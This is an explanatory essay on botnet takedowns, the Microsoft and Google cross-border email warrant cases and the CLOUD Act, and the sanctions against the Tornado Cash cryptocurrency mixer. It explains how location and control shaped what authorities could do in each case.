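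Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues had already complained that "botnet size" is poorly defined and that different measures give widely different results. *Just How Big is Your Botnet* compares several measures using records of botnets tracked for more than nine months. Stone-Gross and colleagues adopt their distinction between a botnet's *footprint*, the total number of machines it has infected over time, and its *live population*, the number in contact with the server at the same time. Defenders need to know the live population to prepare for an imminent attack and the footprint to clean every infected machine.

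Neither number gives the machines' locations. An address leads to an internet provider, which can look up the customer who was using it at the time. Çetin and colleagues studied one provider's network and matched infected addresses to 343 customers, but they identified the type of infected device for only 124. The other 219 customers knew that something in the house was infected, but not whether it was, for example, the printer or a security camera.

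### Conficker, cut off but not removed

Containing a botnet can mean cutting off its operators' control, removing every copy of the program, or preventing reinfection. Defenders may succeed at one and fail at the others, as the history of Conficker shows.

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread quickly through Windows computers. Every day, each infected machine computed 250 domain names with eight endings and tried to contact them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) points out that defenders had to block all 250 names every day because the operators needed to register only one.

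In early 2009, Microsoft, antivirus firms, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group to block the domain names that infected machines contacted for updates. They mostly succeeded, but small mistakes twice in March let the operators reach some of the machines and install a new version. This version computed 50,000 names a day under more than a hundred domain endings, and could also receive updates from other infected machines. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that buying all those names at market prices would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year, while the operators had only needed to change a little code. The defenders could keep up only because the organisations that manage the endings could block names without anyone buying them.

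The defenders eventually won. The operators used some of the machines to sell fake antivirus software in April 2009 but later abandoned the botnet, and in 2011 police arrested several people connected with the fraud. For years afterwards, the infected machines kept contacting the defenders' sinkhole, which sent them no commands.

This gave Asghari and colleagues an unusual opportunity to see how quickly infections disappear when nobody is working to keep them going. They used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 and studied 62 countries. To reduce the errors that changing addresses cause, they counted the average number of different addresses in an hour. This misses machines that are switched off, but it still shows how fast the total is falling. After a peak around the end of 2010, the count in each country followed a curve of the form

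H × e^(−γt),

where H is the peak, t is the number of weeks since then and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which amounts to a fall of about 37% a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. At the median rate, it would take about thirty years for a million infections to fall to one.

Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify and support customers with infected machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries cleaned up Conficker any faster. Some providers may have ignored it because its operators had lost control of it. That would be understandable, since cleaning a customer's computer costs a provider money and the program was no longer doing much harm. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari says the people whose computers were still infected "might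 remain infected forever".

### Gameover Zeus and Mozi: no server to seize

Gameover Zeus was a peer-to-peer version of Zeus, a program for stealing banking passwords. It appeared in 2011, and Mohammed and colleagues put its peak at about 200,000 machines. Each infected machine kept a list of others and shared parts of it, and some machines acted as relays. If a machine couldn't find any others, it computed domain names as Torpig did.

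Defenders can break up such a network by adding their own machines to it. They get the infected machines to replace the addresses on their lists with the defenders' addresses, until the infected machines can no longer reach each other. With Gameover Zeus, defenders also had to control the backup names, because an isolated machine could have used one to find its operators again. Researchers had already interfered with an earlier peer-to-peer botnet, Storm, from within by posing as relays and rewriting the links in the spam it sent.

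By the end of 2014, defenders were running a sinkhole for Gameover Zeus, and nearly 1.9 million addresses contacted it in six weeks. As with Torpig, there were probably far fewer machines than addresses. Asghari and colleagues describe the attempt to take over the botnet as "more a tug of war" than a final victory, because its operators might regain contact with the machines and move them out of the sinkhole. In a peer-to-peer network, a few machines that defenders missed can be enough to spread a new version of the program.

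Asghari and colleagues found that about 15% of the addresses in the Gameover Zeus sinkhole also appeared in the Conficker sinkhole. Many machines can share an address, or use it at different times, so the researchers repeated the comparison day by day and found a 6% overlap. Even 6% is surprisingly high, since each program had infected only a small share of the world's computers. Machines left uncleaned because Conficker was harmless were apparently still vulnerable to more harmful programs.

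In late 2023, someone sent Mozi's machines an update that replaced the program with another, which shut down all network activity. Mohammed and colleagues report that nobody knows who sent it, though it may have been Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities. The update went further than a sinkhole, which only cuts off orders to the program, because it deleted copies of the program itself. Many people described it as a complete takedown.

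Almost two years later, Mohammed and colleagues still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Other researchers had found daily averages of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so the botnet seems to be only somewhat smaller than before. These counts rely on network addresses and could be quite inaccurate, but Mozi is clearly still spreading. Every infected device can pass on its copy, and many devices still have the same weaknesses. There may no longer be any operators for defenders to cut off.

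### Cleaning up Mirai one household at a time

If a program is in millions of homes, perhaps the people who live there can remove it. Çetin and colleagues tested this at a medium-sized European internet provider with several million customers. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined the connections of 40 customers, emailed another 40 and told the remaining 43 nothing for 14 days.

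Quarantined customers who tried to open a web page saw a notice about the infection and how to remove it. They could reach only 41 websites, including those of antivirus firms and online banks, and a forum for elderly people. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, ask the provider's staff for help, or wait 30 days.

The researchers looked for signs of infection in the darknet, the honeypot and daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit that monitors compromised machines. An infected machine might go unnoticed for a few days, so they watched for another 21 days after the first 14. If they saw any sign of Mirai in that time, they counted the customer as still infected.

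| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Mirai was removed by 92% of the quarantined customers, but also by 74% of those who were told nothing. The benefit of quarantine was therefore about 18 percentage points, though with groups this small, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points. Infections also ended significantly sooner in the quarantined group than in the group without a notice. Emails made no detectable difference, and only half of the people in the email group who later agreed to an interview remembered getting one.

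Many customers recovered without help partly because Mirai normally runs only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off stops it. The researchers infected seven devices in the laboratory and rebooted them, and Mirai stopped running on all seven. But rebooting doesn't fix the weakness that let Mirai in. When they reconnected the devices to the internet, six caught it again in less than an hour on average, the router in under two minutes. The camera escaped because it blocked logins for 30 minutes after each wrong password.

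Few customers were infected again, although one would expect reinfection almost at once. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only 5 showed signs of Mirai in the following five months. Some had changed a password or disconnected a device, and one claimed to have thrown the device away. About a third of those in quarantine had run a virus scanner on their PC, which could hardly help if the infection was in a camera. These actions don't explain why most of the customers who were told nothing also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory.

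Quarantine therefore looks worthwhile, but the trial involved a single provider and a program that customers could remove by unplugging the device. A program that survived a restart would be much harder to remove. Providers also have little incentive to pay for quarantine. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and some complained that they couldn't work.

### Kimwolf

The same kinds of household device still fill botnets. Aisuru emerged in late 2024 and soon carried out record-breaking attacks. In October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant that could also reach devices behind home routers, which normally block direct contact from outside. In January 2026 the security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was exploiting. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but the operators of several other botnets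 copied its method and began competing for the same devices.

On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had acted with Canada and Germany against the infrastructure of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Investigators seized domain names and virtual servers. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices. Akamai, an internet company that took part in the operation, estimates that Aisuru and Kimwolf together had between one and four million devices. Because that range is so wide, any precise figure for Kimwolf alone deserves some suspicion.

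Seizing the servers cut off the operators, at least for a time, but it did not delete the program from infected television boxes or fix the weakness that Kimwolf's imitators were using. On 20 May, according to KrebsOnSecurity, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf, and he faces charges in Canada and the United States. If the charges are true, his arrest removes someone who could have set up new servers, but his competitors can still try to take over the devices he controlled.

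## Data with no fixed country: the Microsoft and Google warrant cases

Police who want to seize a botnet's server have to find the building it is in, but detectives often want data instead, such as a drug dealer's emails. The company that runs his account may have its headquarters nearby but store his messages on disks in another country, or in several. American courts spent more than four years on whether a judge could make such a company hand over the messages. They had to decide where the emails were and where a search of them would take place.

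### Why a warrant names a place

A search warrant lets officers enter somewhere they would otherwise have no right to be. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the warrant to describe the place they will search and the things they will seize. Judge Susan Carney, who wrote the opinion in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016) for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, recalled that this rule was a response to British officials' use of general warrants to search American colonists indiscriminately. Naming a place limits the search, so an officer with a warrant for one flat can't also search the flat next door.

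The place to be searched also determines which country's courts can authorize the search. Federal rules let American judges issue warrants for places in the United States and a few outside it, such as its embassies. A warrant from New York does not require anyone in Ireland to allow a search there.

A subpoena, by contrast, orders a person to retrieve documents and hand them over. In 1968 the Second Circuit held that a bank couldn't refuse to give a grand jury its records in Frankfurt just because its customers might sue. In 1983 the same court made a Swiss commodities trader, Marc Rich & Co., produce papers from abroad, holding that the test was whether the company controlled them.

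Subpoenas are easier to get than warrants, because the government doesn't need probable cause to believe that the documents contain evidence of a crime. So when Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, it required a warrant for many private emails. But under the Act the email company, not the police, finds the messages and hands them over, so the warrant works much like a subpoena. Congress had little reason to worry about the difference then, two years after Federal Express launched a service that delivered emails on paper within two hours.

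### Emails in Dublin

On 4 December 2013, James Francis, a magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for an MSN email account after finding probable cause to believe that someone was using it for drug trafficking. The warrant was on a standard form for searching "premises", and whoever filled it in had listed the email account as the premises. The government served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

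Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were in Dublin. Its system had put them there because of the country the customer named when signing up. Microsoft stored emails near its customers to reduce delays, and it didn't check where they really lived. Its staff in the United States could have retrieved the emails with a database program, but the company refused and asked the court to cancel that part of the warrant.

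Francis ruled against Microsoft in 2014. He called the warrant a hybrid because the government had to obtain it like a search warrant but the company carried it out like a subpoena. No American officer would enter the Dublin data centre, and he thought the seizure would happen in the United States, where officials would read the emails. He also doubted that Congress had meant investigators to rely on mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one state asks another to collect evidence. The treaty process was slow, and many countries had no treaty with the United States. The district's chief judge, Loretta Preska, upheld his ruling. Microsoft and the government then agreed that she should hold the company in contempt, which ensured that it could appeal.

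The Second Circuit reversed the ruling on 14 July 2016. Both sides accepted that the Act did not apply abroad, because American courts presume that a statute covers only the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In a separate opinion, Judge Gerard Lynch (2016) gives the example of the law against possessing drugs. It doesn't mention the United States, but nobody thinks it forbids a Dutchman to possess marijuana in the Netherlands.

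The parties disputed whether this warrant applied the Act at home or abroad. The Supreme Court had told judges to decide such questions by identifying a statute's "focus" and asking where the relevant conduct occurs. The Second Circuit held that the focus was the customer's privacy, and that Microsoft would invade it in Dublin by collecting the emails there on the government's behalf. It distinguished Microsoft from the bank and the Swiss trader because they had to produce their own business records, while Microsoft would be handing over emails it held for a customer.

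Lynch voted with the other two judges but disagreed with much of their reasoning. He wrote that privacy is an abstract concept with no obvious location, and he thought it at least as plausible that an invasion of privacy occurs where the customer lives. He called the location of an electronic document on a foreign server "merely virtual" in important ways, since employees can read it without leaving their desks in America. The majority answered that even messages in the cloud have "a discernible physical location", whereas it is possible that nobody involved knows who the customer is or where he lives.

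The majority was right that the emails were physically in Dublin, but Lynch makes the better point that their location shouldn't matter so much. Microsoft could have moved them to Redmond whenever it liked, and a warrant would then have covered them. So a customer's protection from the government depended on where the company chose to store the data, and a drug dealer in Ohio could get that protection by claiming to live in Ireland.

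Lynch accepted the result because he saw no sign that Congress had considered emails stored abroad, but he did not consider it "a rational policy outcome". In January 2017 the court's active judges split four to four on whether to rehear the case, so the decision stood.

### Files in several countries at once

Google was already relying on that decision to resist two warrants from August 2016, one about a fraud and the other about stolen trade secrets. The suspects lived in the United States, and both the crimes and the communications the FBI wanted to read had taken place there. Google gave the FBI only the data it could confirm was on American servers.

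Google and the government agreed on how the storage worked. Google may divide a file into shards and keep them in different countries. Its network also moves some data automatically, as often as needed to stay fast and reliable. A file could therefore change country between when the government asked for a warrant and when it served it. Google said that for some of its services it couldn't determine where the data were at a given moment. Its legal staff, all of them in the United States, could still retrieve a customer's file.

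Google could retrieve a file without being able to say where it was. The file was still stored somewhere, but its parts were in different places and kept moving.

The magistrate judge in Pennsylvania ordered Google to hand over the rest (Rueter 2017, *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google*). He assumed for the sake of argument that the Act was about privacy, as the Second Circuit had held. But he treated the seizure and the search as separate events and asked where each would occur.

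Officers seize property when they meaningfully interfere with someone's possession of it. Rueter relied on a 1987 case in which a policeman searching a flat wrote down the serial numbers of a stereo he suspected was stolen. The Supreme Court held that this was not a seizure, because writing down a number takes nothing away from anyone. Google regularly moved customers' files between data centres without telling them, and they could still use their accounts. Rueter reasoned that sending the data to California would interfere with their possession no more than these moves did, so no seizure would happen abroad.

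A search occurs when the government violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. According to Rueter, that violation would happen only when FBI agents looked at the files in Pennsylvania. Gathering the data from foreign servers created only a possible invasion of privacy. He borrowed the Supreme Court's example of a policeman who walks down a street with a microphone powerful enough to pick up conversations inside the houses, but who isn't searching them if the microphone is off.

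Both steps are open to question. Rueter himself quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who says a government that copies data "obtains possession" of something it can keep for future use, which sounds a lot like seizing it. If a search happens wherever the police read the files, they can choose its location by choosing where to read. The same reasoning implies that a Russian official who made a company in Moscow copy an American's emails from a server in Virginia would have searched nothing in the United States, which few Americans would accept.

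By this point judges had proposed several ways to decide where the important event takes place. One came from Reena Raggi, who had wanted the Second Circuit to rehear the Microsoft case. She thought that what counts is where the company discloses the messages. The tests give these results:

| Where the event takes place | Microsoft's customer | Google's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the company stores the data (Second Circuit) | Ireland | Possibly several countries, which change |
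| Where the company discloses the data (Raggi) | United States | United States |
| Where officials read the data (Rueter) | United States | United States |
| Where the customer lives (suggested by Lynch) | Unknown | United States |

Only the first test is hard to apply to Google's system, and the last is hard to apply to Microsoft's anonymous customer. The table can't show which test is correct, because the judges agreed about nearly all the physical facts but disagreed about which of them should matter under a privacy law.

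### Which country to ask

In the Microsoft case, the government could have asked Ireland for help under a treaty, and the emails would have stayed in Dublin while it waited. In the Google case, the government told the court that data might be in Finland or Singapore one day and in Chile or Belgium the next. Even if the government asked the right country in time, the police there might find only one shard of the data, and no Google employee in that country could retrieve the rest. The government complained that if Google's reading of the law was correct, some Google customers' data would be beyond the reach of any court order.

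Rueter agreed that nobody could say which country's sovereignty the order would affect. This was a serious practical problem for the treaty system, but it doesn't follow that the order affected no country. A file can have shards in three foreign countries even if nobody knows which three. His argument is stronger when combined with the fact that the suspects and the crimes were in the United States. A country that happened to hold a shard for a few hours therefore had little reason to complain. If Google had divided an Irish customer's emails in the same way, Ireland would have had a much better reason to complain, wherever the shards were.

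Google asked the district court to review the order, and the court upheld it in August 2017. Many other American courts disagreed with the Microsoft decision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019).

### Control instead of location

The Supreme Court heard arguments in the Microsoft case on 27 February 2018. On 23 March, the president signed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. It added a rule to the 1986 law, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. When that law requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose a customer's data, the provider must do so for any data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

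The government then obtained a new warrant for the same emails. On 17 April 2018, the Supreme Court found in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* that no dispute remained between the two sides. It set aside the Second Circuit's judgment and ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case as moot. The Court never decided where a search of someone's emails takes place, a question that no longer mattered for American warrants of this kind.

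A judge applying the new rule needs to know which company can produce the data and whether American courts have power over that company, but not where the data are. The U.S. Department of Justice stresses that the CLOUD Act didn't extend this power to any new companies. The company's location or its business in the United States still matters, but that is usually much easier to establish than the location of a shard.

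The U.S. Department of Justice also says that the CLOUD Act only clarified what the law had always been. The department lost in 2016, so it had an interest in taking this view, but the Budapest Convention on cybercrime gives it some support. More than 60 countries had joined the convention by 2019. Members must be able to order anyone in their territory to hand over data in that person's possession or control, and the convention makes no exception for data stored abroad. The department lists Ireland among the countries that claim this power.

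Investigators can do more with control over data than with access alone. An order to preserve emails can stop a company from deleting them, wherever the disks are. Giving the police a copy doesn't contain the data, though, because the company still has the originals and the customer can keep writing from the same account unless someone orders the company to close it.

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, takes a similar approach. A judge in one member state can order a company's representative in another to produce emails, wherever the company stores them. The company normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Companies from outside the EU that offer email services there must appoint a representative to receive these orders. American law has no such requirement, and its courts must already have jurisdiction over the company.

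People's location still matters under the Regulation. An authority that wants someone's emails must usually notify the representative's country, which can refuse on certain grounds. The authority needn't notify that country if it has good reason to believe the crime took place in its own territory and the person lives there. This is close to the distinction Lynch thought should matter in the Microsoft case.

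### Are data really different?

Jennifer Daskal, a law professor, argued in "The Un-Territoriality of Data" (2015) that data do not fit rules that depend on territory. Rueter quotes two of her reasons. People who store files in the cloud often don't know where the files are, because algorithms decide where to store them. Companies also mix different people's data, so investigators often can't separate the data by nationality or location as American law requires. In her view, an email's location is a poor guide to which rules should protect it if neither the sender nor the police can tell which country it is in.

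Andrew Keane Woods, also a law professor, took the opposite view in "Against Data Exceptionalism" (2016). He argued that data are stored on physical machines, and that courts have long dealt with property that is intangible or easy to move or divide. A debt has no physical form, but judges have worked out which courts can deal with it. Bank deposits cross borders in seconds and are still subject to the law.

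The history of the CLOUD Act favours Woods on one important point. To deal with a file in moving shards, Congress used a rule that courts had applied to paper records in Frankfurt fifty years earlier, so it didn't need a new theory of place. The Second Circuit had objected that a bank's records belong to the bank, while Microsoft was a caretaker for its customers' emails. That is a good reason to require a warrant rather than a subpoena, but it is less clear why the country where the emails are stored should matter. Lynch mentions a 1973 case in which the same court partly upheld a subpoena requiring an accountant to produce a client's papers from locked filing cabinets.

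Daskal is still right about why the older rule was needed. Somebody usually decides to send money to Frankfurt, and the bank knows it is there. But nobody chose which country held Google's shards, and no customer could have relied on that country's laws. Woods shows that courts can manage without a location, but not that data have a useful one. Both could consistently support a rule based on control, though for different reasons.

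### What location used to settle

The location of paper records usually determined which state could authorise a search. When authority depends on who controls the data, several states may have it. A company may have offices in a dozen countries, each of which can order it to produce the same email, and some of those countries may forbid it to obey the others. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledges that companies may have to choose which country's law to break.

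The CLOUD Act is meant to reduce such conflicts through agreements between governments. Each country lifts its legal restrictions so that companies can answer the other's orders directly in cases of serious crime. The orders must concern specific people or accounts and be open to review by an independent authority. The other country may not use them to target Americans or anyone in the United States. The law firm Shearman & Sterling notes that companies can challenge an order that creates a conflict of laws. But the Act's procedure for this covers only foreign customers who live abroad, and only conflicts with the laws of countries that have such an agreement, so companies have less protection when an order conflicts with another country's laws.

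A state that hosts a data centre also loses some control over foreign investigators' access to the data stored there. Under the Second Circuit's rule, American investigators had to ask Ireland for the emails in Dublin, and an Irish authority could examine the request. Under the CLOUD Act, they can demand the emails directly from Microsoft. This is hard to object to if the customer is an American who lied about his address, but more troubling if he is an Irishman who has never left Ireland and whose only connection with the United States is his email provider.

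A company might still keep data from American courts by giving an independent foreign firm the only means of reading it, though moving the disks would not help. A judge would then have to decide whether the company still controlled the data. The answer might depend on contracts and passwords, which can be as hard to trace as shards of data.

End-to-end encryption can separate possession from control more completely, because only the users' own devices can decrypt a message. The company may have the whole message and still be unable to tell the police what it says. The U.S. Department of Justice concedes that CLOUD Act agreements don't solve this problem.

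Some data has no provider that police can serve with an order. A man who runs his own email server at home controls the data himself, and if the police order him to produce his emails, he may delete them first. The police would do better to find the server and get a search warrant for its address. Neither approach works for a program that thousands of strangers store and nobody controls, because there is no single place to search and nobody who can comply with an order.

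## Tornado Cash: a program copied to every node and controlled by no one

Tornado Cash is a program that lets people move cryptocurrency without revealing which account it came from. Thousands of computers around the world hold copies of it. Between 2022 and 2025, the US government tried to stop people from using it, and police in two countries arrested people who had written it.

### One record on thousands of computers

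A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in common and add to in batches called blocks. No single computer has the official version. Tornado Cash runs mainly on a blockchain called Ethereum, whose network has about 7,500 computers, according to *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Each computer, called a node, checks every new block against the same rules and updates its own copy of the record.

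Ethereum's currency is ether, or ETH. People hold it at addresses, which are strings of characters that work much like account numbers. Anyone can look up every payment to or from an address, but the record doesn't include the owner's name.

A smart contract is a program stored in this record. It has an address too, and it can hold ether. A simple one might keep a deposit until a certain date and then pay it back. The program runs only when someone sends a transaction to its address. Every node then runs the same instructions on the same data and should get the same result.

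A contract's address therefore identifies an entry in the record, not a place, and every node has a copy of that entry. If the police seize one node, they remove one copy, and the owner can download the record again on another computer. A node cut off from the network could still run its copy of the contract, but nobody else would accept the result, so any ether it paid out would be worthless.

### Hiding a payment in a crowd

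Brownworth and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who wants to chip in for a surprise party without the guest of honour noticing the payment. The friends all know each other's addresses, so he needs to get some ether to an address that nobody can connect with him. With Tornado Cash he would do it like this:

1. Charlie's computer picks a secret random number and calculates a second number from it, called a commitment. Nobody can work out the secret from the commitment.
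2. He sends exactly 1 ETH to the contract along with the commitment, which the contract adds to a public list.
3. Some days later he sends the contract a new address and a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that he knows the secret behind one of the unused commitments on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and sends 1 ETH to the new address.

If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ETH, an observer who sees a withdrawal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing whose it is. If only Charlie has made a deposit, he gets no privacy. Each contract, or pool, accepts deposits of only one size (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ETH), because someone who put in 3.7 ETH and took out 3.7 ETH would be easy to spot. Charlie's new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, so he can ask a *relayer* to submit the withdrawal for a small cut.

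At first the developers could still change the pools, but in 2020 they irreversibly gave up that power, as the law firm Sidley's newsletter *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) explains. Since then nobody has been able to alter or delete the pools without changing Ethereum itself. In a partial precedent for such a change, most of Ethereum's participants agreed in 2016 to rewrite the record to undo a large theft. Those who refused carried on with the old record as a separate blockchain.

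Holders of a token called TORN could still change other parts of the project by vote. In May 2023 an attacker seized control of the voting, and the token's price immediately fell by 40%, but the attacker could not rewrite the pools' code.

### Sanctions on a program

In early 2022 the blockchain project Ronin announced the theft of more than $600 million in cryptocurrency. The thieves, a North Korean group called Lazarus, sent stolen funds through Tornado Cash. On 8 August the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs sanctions, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons. OFAC claimed that criminals had used the program to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. Prosecutors later accused one of the developers of helping to conceal over $1 billion.

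OFAC listed the website and the addresses of the pools, and prohibited Americans and anyone in the United States from dealing with them. The main websites soon went offline. GitHub, where the developers published their code, removed it and suspended their accounts. Some exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for dollars, blocked transactions involving the pools. Makers of digital wallets disabled access or added warnings. Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days after OFAC's announcement.

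None of this changed the pools. A user who knew how could still send them a transaction directly, and the developers had already published the website's code, so other people could put up copies.

### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues compared weekly activity in the four ether pools before and after the announcement, using Ethereum's record from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Fall |
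|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | 63% |

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, followed Tornado Cash on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon until June 2025. They report that activity on all three blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month. The decline was nearly as large on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon as on Ethereum, although both have weaker ties to American infrastructure. They suggest that the same wallets serve all three, so a wallet maker that blocks Tornado Cash on one tends to block it on the others.

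The two falls are closer than they look. Cristodaro and colleagues compare the weeks just after the sanctions with a very busy starting point, which they put at more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum. That can't be the average for the whole period before the sanctions, because their table lists only 201,751 deposits in the ether pools up to June 2025, a total that 3,800 a week would reach in about a year. The 72% fall in total transactions that Brownworth and colleagues found over sixteen months is the safer figure.

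The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools, which matters because a fuller pool hides its users better. Brownworth and colleagues found that balances recovered after an initial rush to withdraw, and that all but the 100 ETH pool held more on average after the sanctions than before, though the months when the pools were new pull down the earlier average. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the ether pools held more than 200,000 ETH, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking. But subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their table leaves about 148,000 ETH in June 2025, roughly a quarter below 200,000, so on this point their own data fit Brownworth and colleagues' findings better.

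### Waiting for a willing block

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only once it is in a block. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum randomly picks one participant to propose the next block. Most of these *proposers* choose a ready-made block from specialists called *builders*, who send their blocks through intermediaries called *relays* (unrelated to the relayers who submit withdrawals). A builder can leave out Tornado Cash transactions, a relay can reject blocks that contain them, and a proposer can choose to accept blocks only from relays that do so.

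Many of them did. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that relays promising to comply with the sanctions at first handled more than 80% of the blocks from builders. Web3 Is Going Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored* reported that such relays accounted for over 51% of all new blocks on 14 October 2022. The share later peaked at 79%. These figures somewhat overstate the exclusion, because every relay that promised to comply let some forbidden transactions through.

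A transaction that one proposer leaves out can go into a later block. If a share *p* of blocks exclude it, and each block is an independent draw, the chance that it is still waiting after *n* blocks is *p*ⁿ, and the average wait is 1/(1 − *p*) blocks. If *p* is 80%, the average wait is 5 blocks, or one minute. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the same estimate in August 2022, in Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*. Even if 99% of blocks excluded the transaction, it would wait 20 minutes on average.

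The measured delay was even shorter. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit what block-makers earn by reordering transactions, found that sanctioned transactions waited a median of 14.93 seconds, compared with 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones. The extra six seconds would hardly inconvenience a money launderer.

On 17 August 2023 a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that from then until December, one firm, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders processed. Titan made about 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks, so by the formula above, users who depended on it alone would have waited about nine blocks, or just under two minutes. If Titan had stopped too, they would have needed a small builder or a proposer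 who still built their own blocks.

The two largest proposers, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout. Those blocks paid 15% to 23% less in priority fees, the tips users add to get a transaction in quickly. Brownworth and colleagues infer that the proposers acted on principle and not for money. But the proposers may have just taken the best offer each time, regardless of who built the block, which would lead them to accept some of these blocks even if they had no view about censorship.

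To shut the transactions out completely, a majority of the participants who vote on new blocks would have had to reject any block containing them. Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt at this. Some researchers want to make even partial exclusion expensive. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) proposes that a builder who leaves out a listed transaction should lose the whole reward for the block. This would make sustained censorship roughly ten times as costly as under earlier proposals.

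### Property that nobody can own

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in September 2022, lost in August 2023, and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. The sanctions rested on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The users argued that the unchangeable pools weren't anybody's property.

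The Fifth Circuit agreed on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Don Willett reasoned that something is property only if someone can own it, and that nobody could own a program that nobody could change, remove or keep others from using. Control was the deciding issue, as under the CLOUD Act, but here the court found that no one controlled the program.

The ruling is narrow. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses the difference between these pools and contracts that their operators can still update or switch off, which remain open to sanctions under the ruling. Developers therefore have an odd incentive to give up the power to stop thieves from using a program, because doing so may put the program beyond the Treasury's reach.

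The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues found little or no recovery in the next three months. They think users had lost confidence, although three months is a short time to win it back.

### The developers

Authorities could still prosecute the pools' developers. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024. In the United States, police arrested another developer, Roman Storm, in August 2023, and prosecutors charged him with three conspiracies: to launder money, to run an unlicensed money transmitting business and to violate sanctions. The pools ran on their own, but most people reached them through a website that someone had to run.

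In August 2025, after five days of deliberation, a Manhattan jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on those charges, starting between 5 and 12 October 2026. Storm had already asked the judge to overturn his conviction for lack of evidence.

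His lawyers have also disputed whether New York was the right place to try him. A related objection failed in September 2026, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated another mixing service, Bitcoin Fog. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found that the government had adequately connected Sterlingov's conduct with Washington. To try someone, a court needs a link between its district and what that person did, and it can find one without deciding where the person's software is.

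### Who bore the cost

Tornado Cash was far easier to detect than a botnet. Its addresses were public, and anyone could count its transactions exactly, but not the number of people making them. Deleting it would have required thousands of independent node operators to change Ethereum together. But most people reached it through a website, a wallet or an exchange, and the companies and developers who provided these had physical locations and bank accounts. Pressure on them cut use by about 70% without changing the program.

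Critics reply that the sanctions punished the wrong people. The six who sued were lawful users, and the sanctions treated someone hiding a salary from neighbours the same way as a North Korean thief. The thief could still use the program and, because he was already breaking the law, had less reason than a lawful user to obey the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues agree that the sanctions stranded legitimate funds and gave users a reason to move to services that are harder to monitor.

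The fall in use doesn't refute this, because both studies counted transactions but couldn't tell which were criminal. The 100 ETH pool lost the most value. Someone with hundreds of millions to hide would naturally choose it, but it also suits rich people who value their privacy. Lawful users provide the crowd that criminals hide in, so driving them away should make laundering harder. But the pools' balances recovered, which suggests that the crowd did not stay small for long.

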